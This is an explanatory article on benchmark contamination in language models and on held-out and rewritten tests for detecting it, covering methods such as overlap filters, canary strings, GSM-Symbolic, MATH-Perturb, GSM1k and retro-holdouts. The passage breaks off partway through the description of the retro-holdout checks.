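# Held-out benchmarks for detecting training on test sets and checking developers' safety claims

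## What is benchmark contamination, and what does a held-out test add?

Benchmark contamination occurs when a machine-learning model's training data contains test questions, their answers, or close copies of them. A contaminated model can score well because the questions are familiar, much as a student can pass an exam whose questions have leaked. The problem predates large language models but became acute with them, because developers train them on much of the public internet, where most benchmarks are also published. The usual remedy is a held-out test, a set of questions not used to build the model. Outsiders compare the model's scores on the public and held-out tests to try to infer how much of the published score reflects ability. Developers also publish safety figures, such as how often a model declines harmful requests, which raises the question of whether the same method can check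 them.

### Training, testing and prediction

A language model takes a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Developers train it in two phases. In the main phase, usually called pretraining, an algorithm goes through an enormous body of text, mostly from the web, and adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the token that actually came next more probable. Companies could gather so much text because nobody has to label it by hand. Developers then tune the model on much smaller, more carefully chosen collections of sample answers to imitate, pairs of better and worse answers, and tasks on which a program or a person rewards success. Test questions can get into the training data in either phase.

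A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. Three come up repeatedly below: MMLU, with 14,042 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects; GSM8K, with school-level math word problems; and HumanEval, with 164 short programming tasks. A benchmark score matters mainly as a prediction of how a model will do on other questions of the same kind. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) explains this inference by treating the test items as a sample from a larger distribution of possible items. We want to know the model's accuracy over the whole distribution, but we only have its accuracy on the sample. If the model is independent of the sample, the two figures differ only by chance, by about one percentage point either way with 10,000 items. Training on the sample removes that independence, so the score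 is no longer a reliable prediction of accuracy on other items.

### One question, several kinds of exposure

Suppose a benchmark contains this question: "A ferry makes 6 crossings a day and carries 14 cars on each. Every car pays 9 euros. How much does the ferry take in a day?" The answer is 756.

The simplest form of contamination is a verbatim copy of the question, which a web crawler collects along with the rest of the benchmark's files. If the copy lacks the answer, the model becomes familiar with the wording but still has to multiply. If "756" follows the question, next-token training directly rewards producing "756", and the model no longer needs to do the arithmetic. A paraphrase has nearly the same effect: "Six times daily a boat sails with fourteen vehicles aboard, each charged €9; find the day's takings." So does a translation: "Un ferry fait 6 traversées par jour avec 14 voitures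 à bord, et chaque voiture paie 9 euros."

If the numbers change to 5 crossings, 20 cars and 8 euros, the memorised answer of 756 no longer helps, but the memorised method still does. Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, found a pair like this in GSM8K, with one problem in the training set and the other in the test set, and left open whether it counts as contamination. Practice on thousands of short word problems about buses and bakeries, none involving a ferry, is further still from training on the test question itself.

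Researchers disagree about whether training on items that resemble the test counts as contamination. *When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) treats training items from roughly the same distribution as the test as a third, "domain-level" form of contamination, after exact and semantic copies. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, distinguish this practice from contamination and say it is not malpractice. The narrower definition seems better, because practising arithmetic is hard to distinguish from learning it. But such practice can still badly distort comparisons between models. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues split 56 models that had not been tuned into older and newer groups, by whether they were released before or after November 2023. At equal pretraining compute, the newer models scored about 7 points higher on MMLU and 19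 points higher on GSM8K. The researchers then trained every model on the same extra material, either roughly 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks or 600,000 mathematics problems, and the lead shrank to half a point on each test, too little to distinguish from zero.

Contamination can be accidental or deliberate. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists several routes, including scraped benchmark files, blog posts and teaching materials that work through the questions, tuning sets that resemble the benchmark, and deliberate inclusion to climb a leaderboard. Only the last is cheating. The others can happen without bad faith because people quickly copy a new benchmark across repositories, forums and derivative datasets, as *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) notes. Machine-written training data is another route. Yang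 and colleagues found rephrased versions of 21 of the 164 HumanEval tasks in CodeAlpaca, a tuning set generated by an OpenAI model.

In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) found that the reinforcement-learning data for Olmo 3, a model whose developers publish its training data, contained at least 49.5% of the ZebraLogic test set word for word. The Olmo team had reported results on ZebraLogic, a logic-puzzle benchmark, and has since corrected the error. The inclusion was accidental, and a developer trying to cheat would be unlikely to publish the evidence. But contamination has the same effect on a score whether or not it is deliberate, so a test score can show at most that a model was exposed to the test, not whether its developer intended this.

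### Overlap filters and canary strings

Developers first defended against contamination by searching their training data for the tests and deleting what they found. An overlap filter does this by matching strings. OpenAI counted a shared run of 13 consecutive words or tokens as contamination for GPT-3, and used a shared run of 50 characters for GPT-4. Such a filter takes little compute and catches the verbatim ferry question, but it misses the paraphrase and the French version. It also raises false alarms, because two unrelated MMLU questions can share the same block of options (such as "True, True" and "False, False").

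To measure how much the blind spot matters, Yang and colleagues had a strong language model reword each test item, discarded any rewording that an overlap check still caught, and trained small models on the rest. Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta, rose from 45.3% to 88.5% on the original MMLU questions. Llama 2 13B rose from 28.7% to 95.3% on GSM8K, and CodeLlama 13B from 36.0% to 81.1% on HumanEval, where GPT-4, then the strongest model in the comparison, scored 67.0%. Training Llama 2 7B on MMLU questions in Chinese raised its English score to 91.1%.

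These figures date from 2023 and describe a worst case. The researchers trained the Llama models on the reworded MMLU for 16 passes. They also gave the original models five worked examples before each MMLU and GSM8K question but gave the retrained models none. Overlap matching detected none of the reworded items, which is unsurprising given how the researchers had selected them. Still, the experiment establishes that a model can learn the answers to a test from text that shares no long string with it. *Contamination Detection for VLMs using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbation* (2025) reports similarly inflated scores in models that take images as well as text.

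Spiesberger and colleagues investigated whether this happens by accident, with realistic amounts of contamination. They searched all of Olmo 3's tuning data and 1% of its pretraining data for "semantic duplicates", training items that differ from a test item in wording but contain what is needed to solve it. Every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, had at least one, as did about 76% of the problems from the competition site CodeForces. They then ran several developers' published filters over the duplicates, and no single method removed more than 6.5%. The Olmo team had already filtered its data, so the remaining duplicates were partly those that filters miss. The filters may catch a larger share of duplicates in raw text, but that share would have to be much larger to be reassuring.

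Yang and colleagues proposed a better filter that retrieves the training items closest in meaning to each test item and uses a strong language model to judge whether any of them restates it. Some developers now use similar methods. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes checking 1,535 training tasks against 3,251 test items by matching exact spans, retrieving near-duplicates and comparing meaning. These methods all require the training data, which few developers release.

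A canary string is a long, unique sequence of characters that a benchmark's creators place in every file so that developers can exclude any document containing it from their training data. According to *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024), BIG-bench, a large collaborative benchmark, put one in each task, and outsiders can also use the string to test models, because a model that can recite it has probably trained on a file that contained it. *Reasons to care about canary strings* reports that Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 can both recite the BIG-bench string. This doesn't prove that they trained on the questions, because the string also appears in blog posts about evaluation.

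According to the same post, Google chooses not to filter on canaries and instead looks for the text of benchmark questions. The post's author thinks this method is weaker, while a commenter who claims direct knowledge of Gemini thinks it is stronger because it works on pages with no canary. Both may have a point, since each method catches pages the other misses, but an outsider cannot tell by inspection which is stronger. A canary also protects only the file that contains it, so the protection is lost if someone retypes or rewords the ferry question on a forum.

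### The score gap

An outsider who cannot see the training data can still measure what the model does. If S_public is a model's score on the public test and S_held-out its score on a held-out test, the score gap is

G = S_public − S_held-out

Suppose a model scores 85% on the public test and 73% on the held-out one. Attributing the 12-point gap to earlier exposure to the public test assumes that the tests are otherwise alike, including in subject matter, difficulty, format and scoring. A model that hadn't trained on the public test could still show a gap because the held-out questions were harder, because of chance in a small sample, or because it found the public answers through a web search during the test.

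The assumption can also fail in the other direction, which is easier to overlook. Spiesberger and colleagues divided benchmarks in half, trained Olmo 3 on copies of one half, and tested it on both. On MBPP, the gap between the halves correctly indicated contamination. After training on exact copies, the model scored 63.0% on the trained half and 48.8% on the other, compared with 46.4% before training. On MuSR, a benchmark of multistep reasoning, accuracy rose from 66.0% to 87.9% on the trained half and 87.3% on the untrained half. The gap was only 0.6 points, although both scores had risen by more than 20 points. Accuracy on a related benchmark of detective puzzles stayed flat, which suggests that the model had learned something about MuSR rather than about reasoning in general, but this evidence is weak because the model scored close to chance on those puzzles.

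A held-out test built the same way as the public one measures only the part of the advantage from contamination that is specific to the public questions. A model may score much lower on the held-out test simply because that test is harder. It may also score only slightly lower despite considerable exposure to the public test, if what it learned there helps with similar questions.

### The ImageNet replication

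The first of these difficulties arose in image recognition before it arose in language models. Throughout the 2010s, researchers competed to classify the labelled photographs in ImageNet. They tuned their models against the same test images for almost ten years, and it was widely believed that some of the progress must have come from adapting to those images. To find out, Recht and colleagues built a new test set from other photographs on Flickr, the original source, uploaded in a similar period. As in the original project, they recruited workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to pick out the pictures that matched each label. They then sampled 10,000 images to resemble the old set.

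Accuracy was 11 to 14 points lower on the new images than on the old ones. The model that scored best on the old images fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, a loss that the researchers equate with about five years of progress in the field. The models' ranking hardly changed, and each additional point of accuracy on the old test corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new one.

Writing A for accuracy, D for the distribution behind the old test and D′ for the one behind the new, one can split the score gap into three parts, as Recht and colleagues do with error rates:

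A_public − A_new = (A_public − A_D) + (A_D − A_D′) + (A_D′ − A_new)

The first bracket is adaptation to the old test images, with outright training on them as the extreme case. The second is a difference in difficulty between the two sources of images. The third is chance, which is far too small at this sample size to explain the fall. If adaptation had caused the fall, the newest models should have lost the most, because they came after the most rounds of tuning on the same images. They lost slightly less than the old ones, which leaves the difference in difficulty as the explanation.

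Recht and colleagues then showed that a small change in how images are selected can change a test's difficulty. They assembled three test sets from the same pool of photographs, all correctly labelled, and varied only the rule for using the workers' votes. When they matched the old test's estimated voting pattern, average accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the old test. It was 3.2 points lower with images that at least 70% of the workers had picked, and 2.1 points higher with the most-picked images. The choice of rule therefore moved average accuracy by about 14 points, roughly the gap between the weakest and strongest tested models that came after AlexNet, an early landmark among neural networks for images.

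Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* that part of the fall was an artefact of the matching itself. Only about ten workers judged each photograph, so some doubtful photographs won as many votes as good ones by luck and entered the new test as their equals. After Engstrom and colleagues collected fresh votes and corrected for this, only 3.6 of the 11.7 points remained unexplained, give or take 1.5.

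These results do not entirely rule out that the old models were adapted to the original test set. Recht and colleagues acknowledge that their check would have missed adaptation that caused the same drop in every model's score, because the ranking would not have changed. But the drop in accuracy did not prove cheating, and anyone who treated it as proof would have accused the whole field because of how the new test set was sampled.

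Model rankings have also held up on a dataset designed to be unlike ImageNet. *ImageNot* (2024) reports that the main model designs of the ImageNet era, trained from scratch on this dataset, rank in the same order as they did on ImageNet. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, concludes that a benchmark's rankings carry over to other settings but its accuracy figures do not. This may not apply to language models, because the ImageNet models shared a training set, whereas each language-model developer chooses its own, and one developer's model may have had far more exposure to a test than its rivals.

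The rate at which a developer says its model refuses harmful requests is also a test score, measured on a stated set of requests. There is no answer key to memorise, because the desired response to every request is a refusal, and the developer openly trains the model to give it. Leaked questions are therefore a smaller worry than the choice of questions. The developer has usually written or selected the requests itself, and a model may refuse those but comply with others that ask for the same thing in different words. A held-out set of requests could in principle reveal the difference, provided that it is no harder than the developer's own set, a condition that proved hard to meet with photographs.

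## How are public test questions rewritten to defeat memorisation?

The easiest held-out test to make is an altered copy of a public one. A rewritten variant is a public test question changed so that a memorised answer no longer helps. How much has to change depends on what the model has memorised. It may have memorised the question's wording, its answer, the method of solving it, or only what a correct option looks like. The ferry question from the last section (6 crossings, 14 cars, 9 euros a car, answer 756) shows which kinds of memorisation each change defeats.

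### New wording, same answer

Paraphrasing a question, as in the earlier example of a boat with fourteen vehicles aboard, prevents a model from answering by recalling the exact text, but the model can still use a learned link between the situation and the answer. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, training on reworded questions raised scores on the originals, and training on the originals presumably raises scores on reworded questions too. A model that scores equally well on the original and the paraphrase may therefore still have been trained on the original.

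A lower score is also hard to interpret. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* used GPT-4o to reword 100 MMLU questions from six subjects and to write a second version of each that described people or things without naming them. On the history questions, the average accuracy of six models fell from 82.3% to 80.2% with these indirect references. With about 17 questions per subject, that is roughly two extra mistakes across the six models. An indirect reference also adds a step, because the model must first work out who or what the question is about. A model relying purely on reasoning could therefore score lower too, although the paper assumes it would show no drop.

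*PersistBench* (2026), a benchmark of how models handle long-term memories, gives an idea of how much newer models' scores vary by chance when questions are paraphrased. It paraphrased 50 items, and the failure rate on one part of the test went from 36% to 34% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, from 70% to 64% for Llama 4 Maverick, and from 68% to 76% for Gemini 3 Pro. These are net changes of only one, three and four items, in different directions, so a gap of a few points after paraphrasing a small test is little evidence of memorisation.

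### New names and numbers from a template

To defeat memory of the answer itself, the numbers have to change. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, did this with templates. For the ferry question, the procedure would be:

1. Mark the variables: "A [vessel] makes *x* crossings a day and carries *y* [vehicles] on each. Every [vehicle] pays *p* euros."
2. Give each variable a range, and set any conditions that the values must meet together. If four owners shared the takings, for example, *xyp* would have to be divisible by 4 to keep the answer whole.
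3. Draw values at random and discard any draw that breaks a condition.
4. Compute the answer from the formula *xyp*. With 5 crossings, 20 cars and 8 euros, it is 800.
5. Check that the problem is solvable and the template correct. The original values must meet the conditions and give 756, and a person should read a sample of the new questions.
6. Generate many complete tests this way, run the model on all of them, and report the average score and the spread.

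Mirzadeh and colleagues made templates from 100 GSM8K test questions and drew 50 versions of each, making 50 parallel tests. They kept the numbers close to the original ranges, read ten samples per template, and rechecked every question that fewer than two models had answered correctly. By their count, 21 of 25 models scored higher on the original questions than they typically did on the variants. Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, fell from 88% to an average of 82.1%, and Mathstral 7B, a mathematics model from the French company Mistral, fell from 80% to 74.0%. Among OpenAI's models, GPT-4o scored almost the same (95% and 94.9%), o1-preview lost about three points, and o1-mini gained one and a half. All of these models are at least two years old.

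Scores stayed close to the originals when only the names changed, and fell further when the numbers changed. Memorised answers would produce this pattern, and Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest contamination as one explanation. Harder arithmetic could also lower scores, since the variants have slightly more three-digit answers. But it probably explains little of the fall, because the two models whose arithmetic the researchers checked could add numbers of up to four digits almost perfectly.

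The statistics are a bigger problem. Phi-3.5-mini's best and worst scores on the 50 tests were about 15 points apart, which the researchers took as a sign of fragile reasoning. But suppose that a model has an 82% chance of getting each question right, independently of the others. Its scores on tests of 100 questions will have a standard deviation of

√(0.82 × 0.18 / 100) ≈ 3.8 points

Phi-3.5-mini's was 3.4, so chance alone can account for the spread. Chance also affects the score on the 100 original questions. Mirzadeh and colleagues found nearly all the drops statistically significant when they treated the original score as exact. In an appendix, they concede that the drops are not significant under a two-sample test, which Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov had recommended because it allows for chance in both scores. The agreement among 21 models is weaker evidence than it seems, because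 they all answered the same 100 originals.

### A small change that requires a new method

A model that has learned to multiply the three numbers will answer every version of the ferry template correctly. To catch it, the rewriter has to change the problem so that this method fails, for example by writing "The fare is 9 euros on the day's first crossing and falls by 1 euro on each later one." The correct answer is then 14 × (9 + 8 + 7 + 6 + 5 + 4) = 546, but a model that still multiplies the three numbers will give 756.

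*MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) applied this idea to 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, a benchmark of American high-school competition problems. Twelve PhD students wrote a simple and a hard variant of each problem, changing as few words as possible. The original solution method still worked on the simple variant but not on the hard one, and both variants had different answers from the original. A second annotator checked every answer. The table shows the accuracy, in percent, of five of the 18 models tested.

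| Model | Original | Simple variant | Hard variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3 | 95.0 | 78.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5 | 91.0 | 78.1 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0 | 62.0 | 39.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5 | 58.4 | 38.7 |
| MetaMath 13B | 21.2 | 7.5 | 5.7 |

The hard variants are more difficult than the originals, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge, so the large falls in scores on them do not measure memorisation. Annotators raised the degree of polynomials, for example, or made numbers too large for brute force. The models' mistakes are more informative. In one original problem, three people are chosen at random from a round table of ten, and the probability that they were sitting in consecutive seats is 1/12. In the hard variant, the three speak in a set order and the second speaker must have been sitting next to both of the others, which lowers the probability to 1/36. Claude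 3.5 Sonnet got this wrong in half of 20 attempts, and about a third of its mistakes came from falling back on the original problem. From a small sample of 20 errors, judged by hand, the researchers roughly estimated that memorisation of this kind caused 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's.

The simple variants provide better evidence about exposure because MATH has a public training set, which supplied 164 of the 279 original problems. MetaMath 13B, a model specialised in mathematics, solved 32.3% of these originals but only 7.3% of their simple variants. On the 115 problems from the test set, its accuracy rose from 5.2% to 7.8%. The accuracy of NuminaMath 7B, another mathematics model, fell from 51.2% to 44.5% on the training problems and stayed at about 33% on the test problems. If the variants were simply harder, accuracy should have fallen on both groups, so training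 on the original problems explains the pattern much better.

A rewriter can also add a detail that doesn't affect the answer. Mirzadeh and colleagues added "five of them were a bit smaller than average" to a problem about picking kiwis, and models often subtracted the five. Such additions lowered GPT-4o's score from 94.9% on the ordinary variants to 63.1%, and o1-preview's from 92.7% to 77.4%. The models seem to have learned that every number in a word problem matters. They could have learned this from any collection of school problems, so the drop isn't evidence that they had seen GSM8K.

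### Answer options and the clues they carry

In a multiple-choice test, a model can memorise the correct option's letter or the list of options, as well as the answer itself. Suppose the ferry question offers (A) 126, (B) 756, (C) 84 and (D) 540, where 756 is correct. Moving 756 to position D works against a model that has memorised only the letter B, and changing the wrong options works against one that has memorised only the full list. Neither change works against a model that has memorised 756. If "none of these" replaces 756, that model can still choose correctly because 756 is missing from the options.

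Testers can also remove the answer options altogether. In *From Small to Large* (2026), twelve models scored 7.4 points higher on medical exam questions they could reconstruct than on those they could not, and the gap grew to 14.5 points when the options were withheld. The options may help a model work out the answer to a question it doesn't remember, so that memory matters more without them. But models may also find questions on common topics easier to reconstruct, and they would answer those better anyway. The study also found that when only the larger of a developer's two models answered a question correctly, that model tended to be less familiar with the question. This is evidence against memorisation as the reason larger models do better.

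A model can also choose the right option because of how it is worded. TruthfulQA tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, and its current version pairs each of 790 questions with one true and one false answer. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, trained a simple classifier on six surface features of the answers: whether an answer opens with a negation, how many negations it contains, how much it hedges, its length in words, the average length of its tokens, and how varied its vocabulary is. The classifier never saw the questions, yet it labelled 68.9% of the answers correctly, where guessing would give 50%. Without the count of negations, its accuracy fell to 62.5%. Negations are a clue because the true reply to a misconception is often "No", and a paraphrase that keeps the "No" does not remove that clue.

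Namjoo and colleagues then removed the pairs that contributed most to the pattern, until 476 remained and the classifier's accuracy fell to 52.2%. This cleaned version ranks 14 open models in much the same order as the full test. A model can still use memorised answers on it, because every pair comes from the public benchmark.

The researchers also had a language model write two new sets of 131 pairs, which a second model and then a person checked for accuracy. One set covered neutral factual topics, without regard to the six features. The other covered the same kinds of misconception as TruthfulQA but reversed the features, so the false answer had the negation, hedging and extra words, while the true answer was a bare positive statement. A model that relies on surface features should score below 50% on the reversed set, and the classifier that used only those features scored zero.

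Namjoo and colleagues used these sets to test nine other classifiers, each of which took as input an existing language model's internal representation of an answer. The one built on Llama 3.2 3B chose the true answer in only 26.7% of the reversed pairs when trained on the full TruthfulQA, and in 45.0% when trained on the cleaned version. Training on the cleaned version significantly improved five of the nine on the reversed pairs, and none changed significantly on the neutral set. Training on TruthfulQA can therefore teach a system what true answers look like instead of what is true. The experiment doesn't show how much this has raised chatbots' published scores, because the researchers tested purpose-built classifiers. But a new test that closely matched TruthfulQA, such as the one described in the next section, could contain the same clue and so fail to expose a model that relied on it.

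### How rewriting goes wrong

Rewriting a question can accidentally change its difficulty. Mirzadeh and colleagues lengthened their questions on purpose, for example by adding a further price cut to a problem about the cost of a phone call. One extra clause lowered Phi-3.5-mini's accuracy from 82.1% to 64.8%, and two lowered it to 44.8%. The drop from the first clause was about three times as large as the drop from changing names and numbers. A rewriter who accidentally adds a step to some questions can therefore create a larger gap in accuracy than the one under investigation.

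Automatic rewriting also introduces errors. *RePro* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) checked three earlier methods and found correct answer keys for only 80% to 87% of the rewritten MATH problems and 87% to 95% of the rewritten GSM8K problems. At 80%, a model that solved every problem would appear to lose 20 points. The errors were more common in harder problems, where people are also less likely to notice them. Original tests have errors too. An audit cited in *RePro* found valid answers for only 59.6% of the mathematics questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level questions.

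Their own method adds a formal proof of each answer. A language model rewrites the problem and screens out ambiguous or impossible versions. Other models translate the rest into Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check proofs, and search for a proof of the answer. A problem survives only if Lean accepts the proof and the proved answer is the quantity the question asks for. A language model, rather than a proof, determines whether the Lean version means the same as the English one. The method produced a usable variant for 88% of the GSM8K problems but only 59% of the MATH problems, and very few for problems from harder competitions.

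Zhou and colleagues tested small open models, with at most 14 billion parameters, on the resulting MATH variants. Qwen2 1.5B's score fell by 21.1 points on the easiest problems and 10.5 on those of middle difficulty, while Llama 3.2 3B scored lower at every level, by up to 15.1 points. Some other models improved, often because the new version stated its conditions more clearly or depended less on a diagram. Rewriting can therefore make a problem easier or harder even when its answer has been verified. The size of the drops had almost no correlation with how much the wording or numbers had changed, so their cause remains unclear. The results are also weak evidence about today's strongest models, which are far larger.

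A language model that rewrites questions may leave traces of its own style. HaluEval QA, a benchmark that Namjoo and colleagues also audited, pairs accurate answers with false ones written by a language model. The false answers average 11.2 words and the accurate ones 2.3. Given one of each at random, the six-feature classifier ranks them correctly about 97% of the time. The same could happen if someone used a model to write new wrong options for a public test but kept the original right ones.

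Finally, a template protects a test only until developers train on it. The GSM-Symbolic templates are public, so anyone can generate unlimited practice questions from them. Mirzadeh and colleagues tuned Phi-3.5 on 10,000 questions from 50 templates with one added clause. The model improved slightly on other templates with one added clause and got worse on templates with two. This suggests that such practice doesn't carry over far, but they kept the training and test templates separate, and practice on the test templates themselves would probably help more. Such training would also be hard to detect. *DVD* (2026), which proposes a detector for training on altered versions of test items, reports that methods based on matching a model's outputs perform poorly when names, setting and narrative order have all changed.

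### A developer's own rewritten test

Some developers use rewritten tests to check their own models. According to *Benchmark Contamination*, a third-party summary, Anthropic's report on its model Claude Mythos Preview, the *System Card* (2026), includes such a check. Anthropic had found that its training data contained most of the question-and-answer pairs from CharXiv Reasoning, a benchmark about charts in scientific papers. It therefore altered the questions or images of 100 items by hand, aiming to keep the difficulty the same. Mythos Preview, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro all scored higher on the altered items than on the originals. Anthropic concluded that memorisation had little effect and reported the model's CharXiv score.

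The result is reassuring but not conclusive. If a model's accuracy is around 80%, chance alone moves a score on 100 items by about 4 points either way. All three models did better on the altered items, which may mean that these were slightly easier, and that could hide a modest advantage from memorising the originals. Anthropic also wrote the altered items and ran the test itself, so the check has the same weakness as any self-reported result.

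Anthropic also found that its training data contained many of the images from MMMU-Pro, another benchmark that combines text and pictures. It judged that variants of equal difficulty would be too hard to make, and left the MMMU-Pro score out of the report.

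## How is a matching test built after the original is public?

Rewriting a public question removes only some of what a model may have memorised. For a matched test, people write entirely new questions and then try to show that the new set matches the public one in content and difficulty. A counterpart to the ferry question might read: "Nora has 200 euros and buys 7 books at 12 euros each. How much does she have left?" Like the original, it takes two steps and has a three-digit answer, 116. But remembering the ferry question, its answer (756) or its method (multiplying every number) doesn't help.

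New questions written by people can also cover all the kinds of problem in the public benchmark, whereas a template produces only variations on one problem, such as the ferry question. However, a new question has no original to compare it with. A tester who rewrites the ferry question can see exactly what changed, but a tester with a matched test has only the average scores on the two tests and must show separately that the new questions are no harder. This proved difficult in the ImageNet replication.

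### GSM1k

In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) applied the ImageNet approach to GSM8K. Their employer, the data company Scale AI, commissioned 1,205 new word problems, called GSM1k, to match the 1,319 in GSM8K's test set.

To match GSM8K, the researchers showed each writer three of its problems and asked for a new one of the same difficulty. The new problem could require only basic arithmetic, and the writer could not use a language model. The researchers measured difficulty by the number of steps in the solution, which they estimated by counting the calculator marks in GSM8K's worked answers. They requested problems with each number of steps in the same proportions as in GSM8K. Reviewers checked the 2,108 drafts, and other workers solved them without seeing the intended answers. The researchers discarded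 every problem on which the two answers differed, which left 1,419, and a final audit left 1,375. Because the new problems tended to have slightly larger answers than GSM8K's, and models do worse with large numbers, the researchers dropped another 170 to make the answer sizes match.

They then checked the match in three ways. First, 19 people who had not written any of the problems looked at groups of five, four from GSM8K and one from GSM1k, and tried to pick the one from GSM1k. The 19 people were right in 21.8% of 1,205 attempts, and guessing would give 20%. This is good evidence that the two sets look alike, because with so many attempts the true rate is unlikely to be above about 24%.

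Second, 14 people solved as many problems as they could in 15 minutes. They solved an average of 4.07 problems from GSM8K and 4.36 from GSM1k, which suggests the new problems are, if anything, slightly easier. But with so few people, the true GSM1k average could be about half a problem lower than the GSM8K average.

The third check used GPT-NeoX-20B and GPT-2, whose training data predates GSM8K. Zhang and colleagues found little difference between the models' scores on GSM8K and GSM1k. For GPT-2, this is almost no evidence that the two sets are equally difficult. Its largest version solved 0.9% of GSM8K and 0.7% of GSM1k, and it would have scored about as low on a much harder test.

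### Which models fell, and by how much

The table gives results, in percent, for eight of the 63 models. The usual prompt shows the model five solved problems from GSM8K's training set. The other prompt uses solved problems from elsewhere and words the answers differently. A positive gap means the model scored lower on the new problems.

| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Gap, usual prompt | Gap, other prompt |
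|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7 | 35.7 | 8.0 | 5.8 |
| Math-Shepherd (Mistral 7B) | 82.6 | 75.4 | 7.2 | 7.4 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2 | 69.0 | 6.2 | 2.3 |
| Phi-3 Medium 128k | 86.9 | 82.5 | 4.4 | −0.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (April 2024) | 89.7 | 89.2 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1 | 92.9 | 0.2 | −1.2 |
| Mistral Large | 85.3 | 85.4 | −0.1 | −1.7 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2 | 82.4 | −2.2 | −0.6 |

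The largest drop was 8 points (13 in an early version of the paper). Zhang and colleagues found the most consistent drops in Microsoft's Phi models and the Mistral family, and weaker signs in the Yi, Xwin, Gemma and CodeLlama families. The strongest models of the time scored about the same on both sets.

Individual gaps are less reliable than the family patterns. For a model that gets three quarters of the questions right, chance alone can move the gap by about 3.4 points either way. The paper labels its p-values as two-tailed, but they are one-tailed, which makes them half the size of two-tailed ones. In a true two-sided test at the 5% level, 17 of the 63 models did significantly worse on GSM1k with the usual prompt. Only five did so with both prompts: Yi-6B-Chat, Math-Shepherd, Phi-1.5, Xwin-Math 13B and Cohere's Command. When the prompt changed, DeepSeekMath 7B's gap went from −3.1 points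 to 6.4 and its GSM8K score rose from 18.7% to 76.0%, probably because the automatic scorer had failed to recognise many of its answers in the usual format.

Models whose scores dropped may still be able to reason. Phi-2 lost about 6 points but still solved half of the new problems, nearly as many as Llama 2 70B, which is more than 25 times its size. A developer may also have trained on GSM8K even if its model shows no gap. Mistral Large was the only model in its family without signs of a drop. Zhang and colleagues thought it unlikely that Mistral had kept the test out of the training data for only its largest model, and leaned towards the explanation that a strong enough model learns to solve such problems whether or not it has seen the test.

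### The probability of the original questions

If a model trained on GSM8K's test questions, it should find their text unusually predictable. Zhang and colleagues therefore computed, for each model whose probabilities they could read, the average log-probability per character of the original test items:

(1/c) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Here xᵢ is the i-th token of an item and c is the item's length in characters. Dividing by characters lets us compare models that split text into tokens differently.

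Models that gave the original questions higher probability tended to have larger gaps, with a rank correlation of 0.36 (p = 0.03). The abstract gives 0.36 as the square of the correlation, which would make the correlation itself 0.6, but a p-value of 0.03 from a few dozen models fits a correlation of 0.36.

Some models did not fit this pattern. Math-Shepherd had one of the largest gaps but gave the questions a fairly low probability. Its developers had trained it with a second model that scored each solution step, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that training this way exposed it to information about GSM8K's solutions but not the questions themselves. The Llemma models gave the questions high probabilities but had almost no gap, and their developers had found a few GSM8K items in the training data. Mixtral 8x22B and its tuned version had the lowest and highest probabilities of all the models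 but similar gaps. Zhang and colleagues conclude that contamination is probably only part of the explanation. Developers may also have trained on similar problems, or released whichever version scored best on GSM8K.

### The retro-holdout method

Counting steps and comparing the sizes of answers works for arithmetic, but few other subjects have such convenient measures of difficulty. In *Benchmark Inflation*, Haimes, Wenner and colleagues (2024) proposed a more general, four-stage procedure for making a "retro-holdout", their term for a held-out set created after the original is public.

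1. Analyse the target. The writers state in one sentence what the benchmark tests, sort its items into groups, and list patterns in content and wording. They record when the original came out, so that no new item mentions a later event or discovery. They also estimate how often the original contains mistakes, because the new set should contain similar ones.
2. Draft. For each new item, a writer draws an original at random, without replacement, and writes a question on a closely related topic with similar sentence structure. For tests of factual knowledge, the researchers recommend collecting facts before writing anything, and completing one category before starting the next.
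3. Test. The draft set goes through four checks, each of which looks for a difference between the two sets.
4. Revise. If the draft fails a check, the writers find out what sets it apart, edit the items and test again.

Haimes and colleagues used no language model to write or edit items, so that no model's writing patterns would enter the test. They built software to guide the revisions. One tool highlights the words that a trained classifier relies on to tell the sets apart. It often highlighted full stops, so the team counted single words and word pairs instead. Other tools map the items by meaning, plot how similar they are, and list the ten most similar pairs in each set.

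### The four checks

The semantic similarity check turns each item into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. It then averages the similarity between all pairs of items within a set and compares this average with the averages from 10,000 random reshufflings of the two sets. The new set fails if its items are more alike or more varied than random mixing would explain. An early draft of the team's set was too varied, which led the team to look more closely at word frequencies.

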